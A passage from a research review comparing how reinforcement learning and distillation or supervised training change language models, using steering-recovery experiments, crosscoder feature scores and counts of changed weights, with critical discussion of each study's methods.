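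recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table averages the published figures over three sets of maths problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 6% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 6% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
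| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 19% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 20% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 24% |

Average recovery was about 76 per cent for the models trained with reinforcement learning. For the distilled models, the paper reports 11 per cent, although the figures in its table average about 8. The fairest comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, which share a base model. On one set of problems, the base model scored 61 per cent and both reasoning models scored above 95. Steering the base model with directions from ORZ-32B raised its score to 82 per cent, while directions from R1-Distill-32B raised it to 66.

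Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation changes the steps themselves. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. Using random directions of the same size made two of the hybrids worse than their base models, and choosing categories at random reduced recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent.

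However, the reasoning model contributes to every solution. It determines where to steer and in which direction, and the researchers trained both the directions and their strength on its outputs. A few tokens can determine how a solution goes, so steering only 6 per cent of them can have a large effect. Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. Yue and colleagues noticed that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers when they have no examples to follow, which steering could prevent. The low recovery for distilled models is ambiguous too, since the method may have failed to find the right directions, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

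Ward and colleagues found a reused direction in the R1-Distill-8B model in the table, yet steering its base model recovered nothing. The two results are compatible because the base model had a signal that could trigger backtracking but apparently lacked the mechanism to respond to it. Distillation may have added that mechanism.

### Comparing features across models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base model on the same maths problems, one with reinforcement learning and one with supervised training on a teacher's solutions. They did this for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B.

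To compare the copies, they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate set of output weights for each model. If a and b are the total sizes of a feature's weights for the trained model and the base model, the score

a / (a + b)

is near 1 if the feature belongs only to the trained model, near 0 if it belongs only to the base model, and 0.5 if both use it equally. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised training produced many features near 1 and some near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few of either.

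That supports reuse, but the score compares only the size of the weights. A feature could have equally large weights in both models and still point in a different direction in each. A new combination of old features also might not appear as a new feature. If the model in the rewriting game had been analysed this way, its macros might have looked like features it already had.

The change in test scores is simpler evidence that models reuse what they learned in pre-training. After reinforcement learning on maths alone, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 20.1 to 50.5 per cent. Each question has five options, so the base model did no better than guessing. Maths problems are unlikely to have taught it everyday facts, so it more probably learned to use knowledge from pre-training, or simply to answer the questions properly.

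Shi and colleagues looked for features behind the gains from reinforcement learning. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, they found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the trained model across five tests. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions, and amplifying them in the base models led those models to answer 13 to 56 per cent correctly.

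These numbers are less impressive than they look, because on the selected questions the base model started at zero and the trained model at 100 per cent. Any change in accuracy therefore had to be a gain for the base model and a loss for the trained model. A model that switched to random guessing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The largest effects go well beyond what guessing would produce, but the smallest do not. Editing random features in the same way would be a better baseline than guessing.

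### How few weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed far fewer of a model's weights than supervised training did. They compared published models before and after training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights unchanged, while supervised training left only 6 to 15 per cent. Several of the methods they counted as reinforcement learning use a fixed set of preferred answers. For the four models that learned from their own new attempts, the range was 68.5 to 86 per cent.

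DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning first, and 86 per cent of its weights did not change. But its base model has 671 billion weights, so about 94 billion changed. The changes were spread over nearly all layers. In the four models checked, the changes had almost the maximum possible rank, so they could alter a layer's output in almost any direction. As with the weight distances in Atari agents, a small change in the weights does not prove that the network kept its concepts.

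Some of the unchanged weights may have received updates too small to record, because the models store weights with limited precision. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring storable values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change.

For two models, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well on average as those from the first run, and all their weights matched to within 0.0001. The remaining weights therefore did not need to change, although the models still used them to compute their answers.

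A model probably needs to change less to reproduce text that it was already likely to write, and this seems to explain the small number of changes better than reward does. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised training on a model's own correct solutions, 91 per cent of the weights stayed the same. Training on preferred answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The same difference in training text may explain part of the contrast that Shi and colleagues found, because their supervised models copied a teacher while the others learned from their own attempts. Supervised training on the base model's own correct solutions, followed by the same crosscoder analysis, would separate the effect of reward from that of the text.
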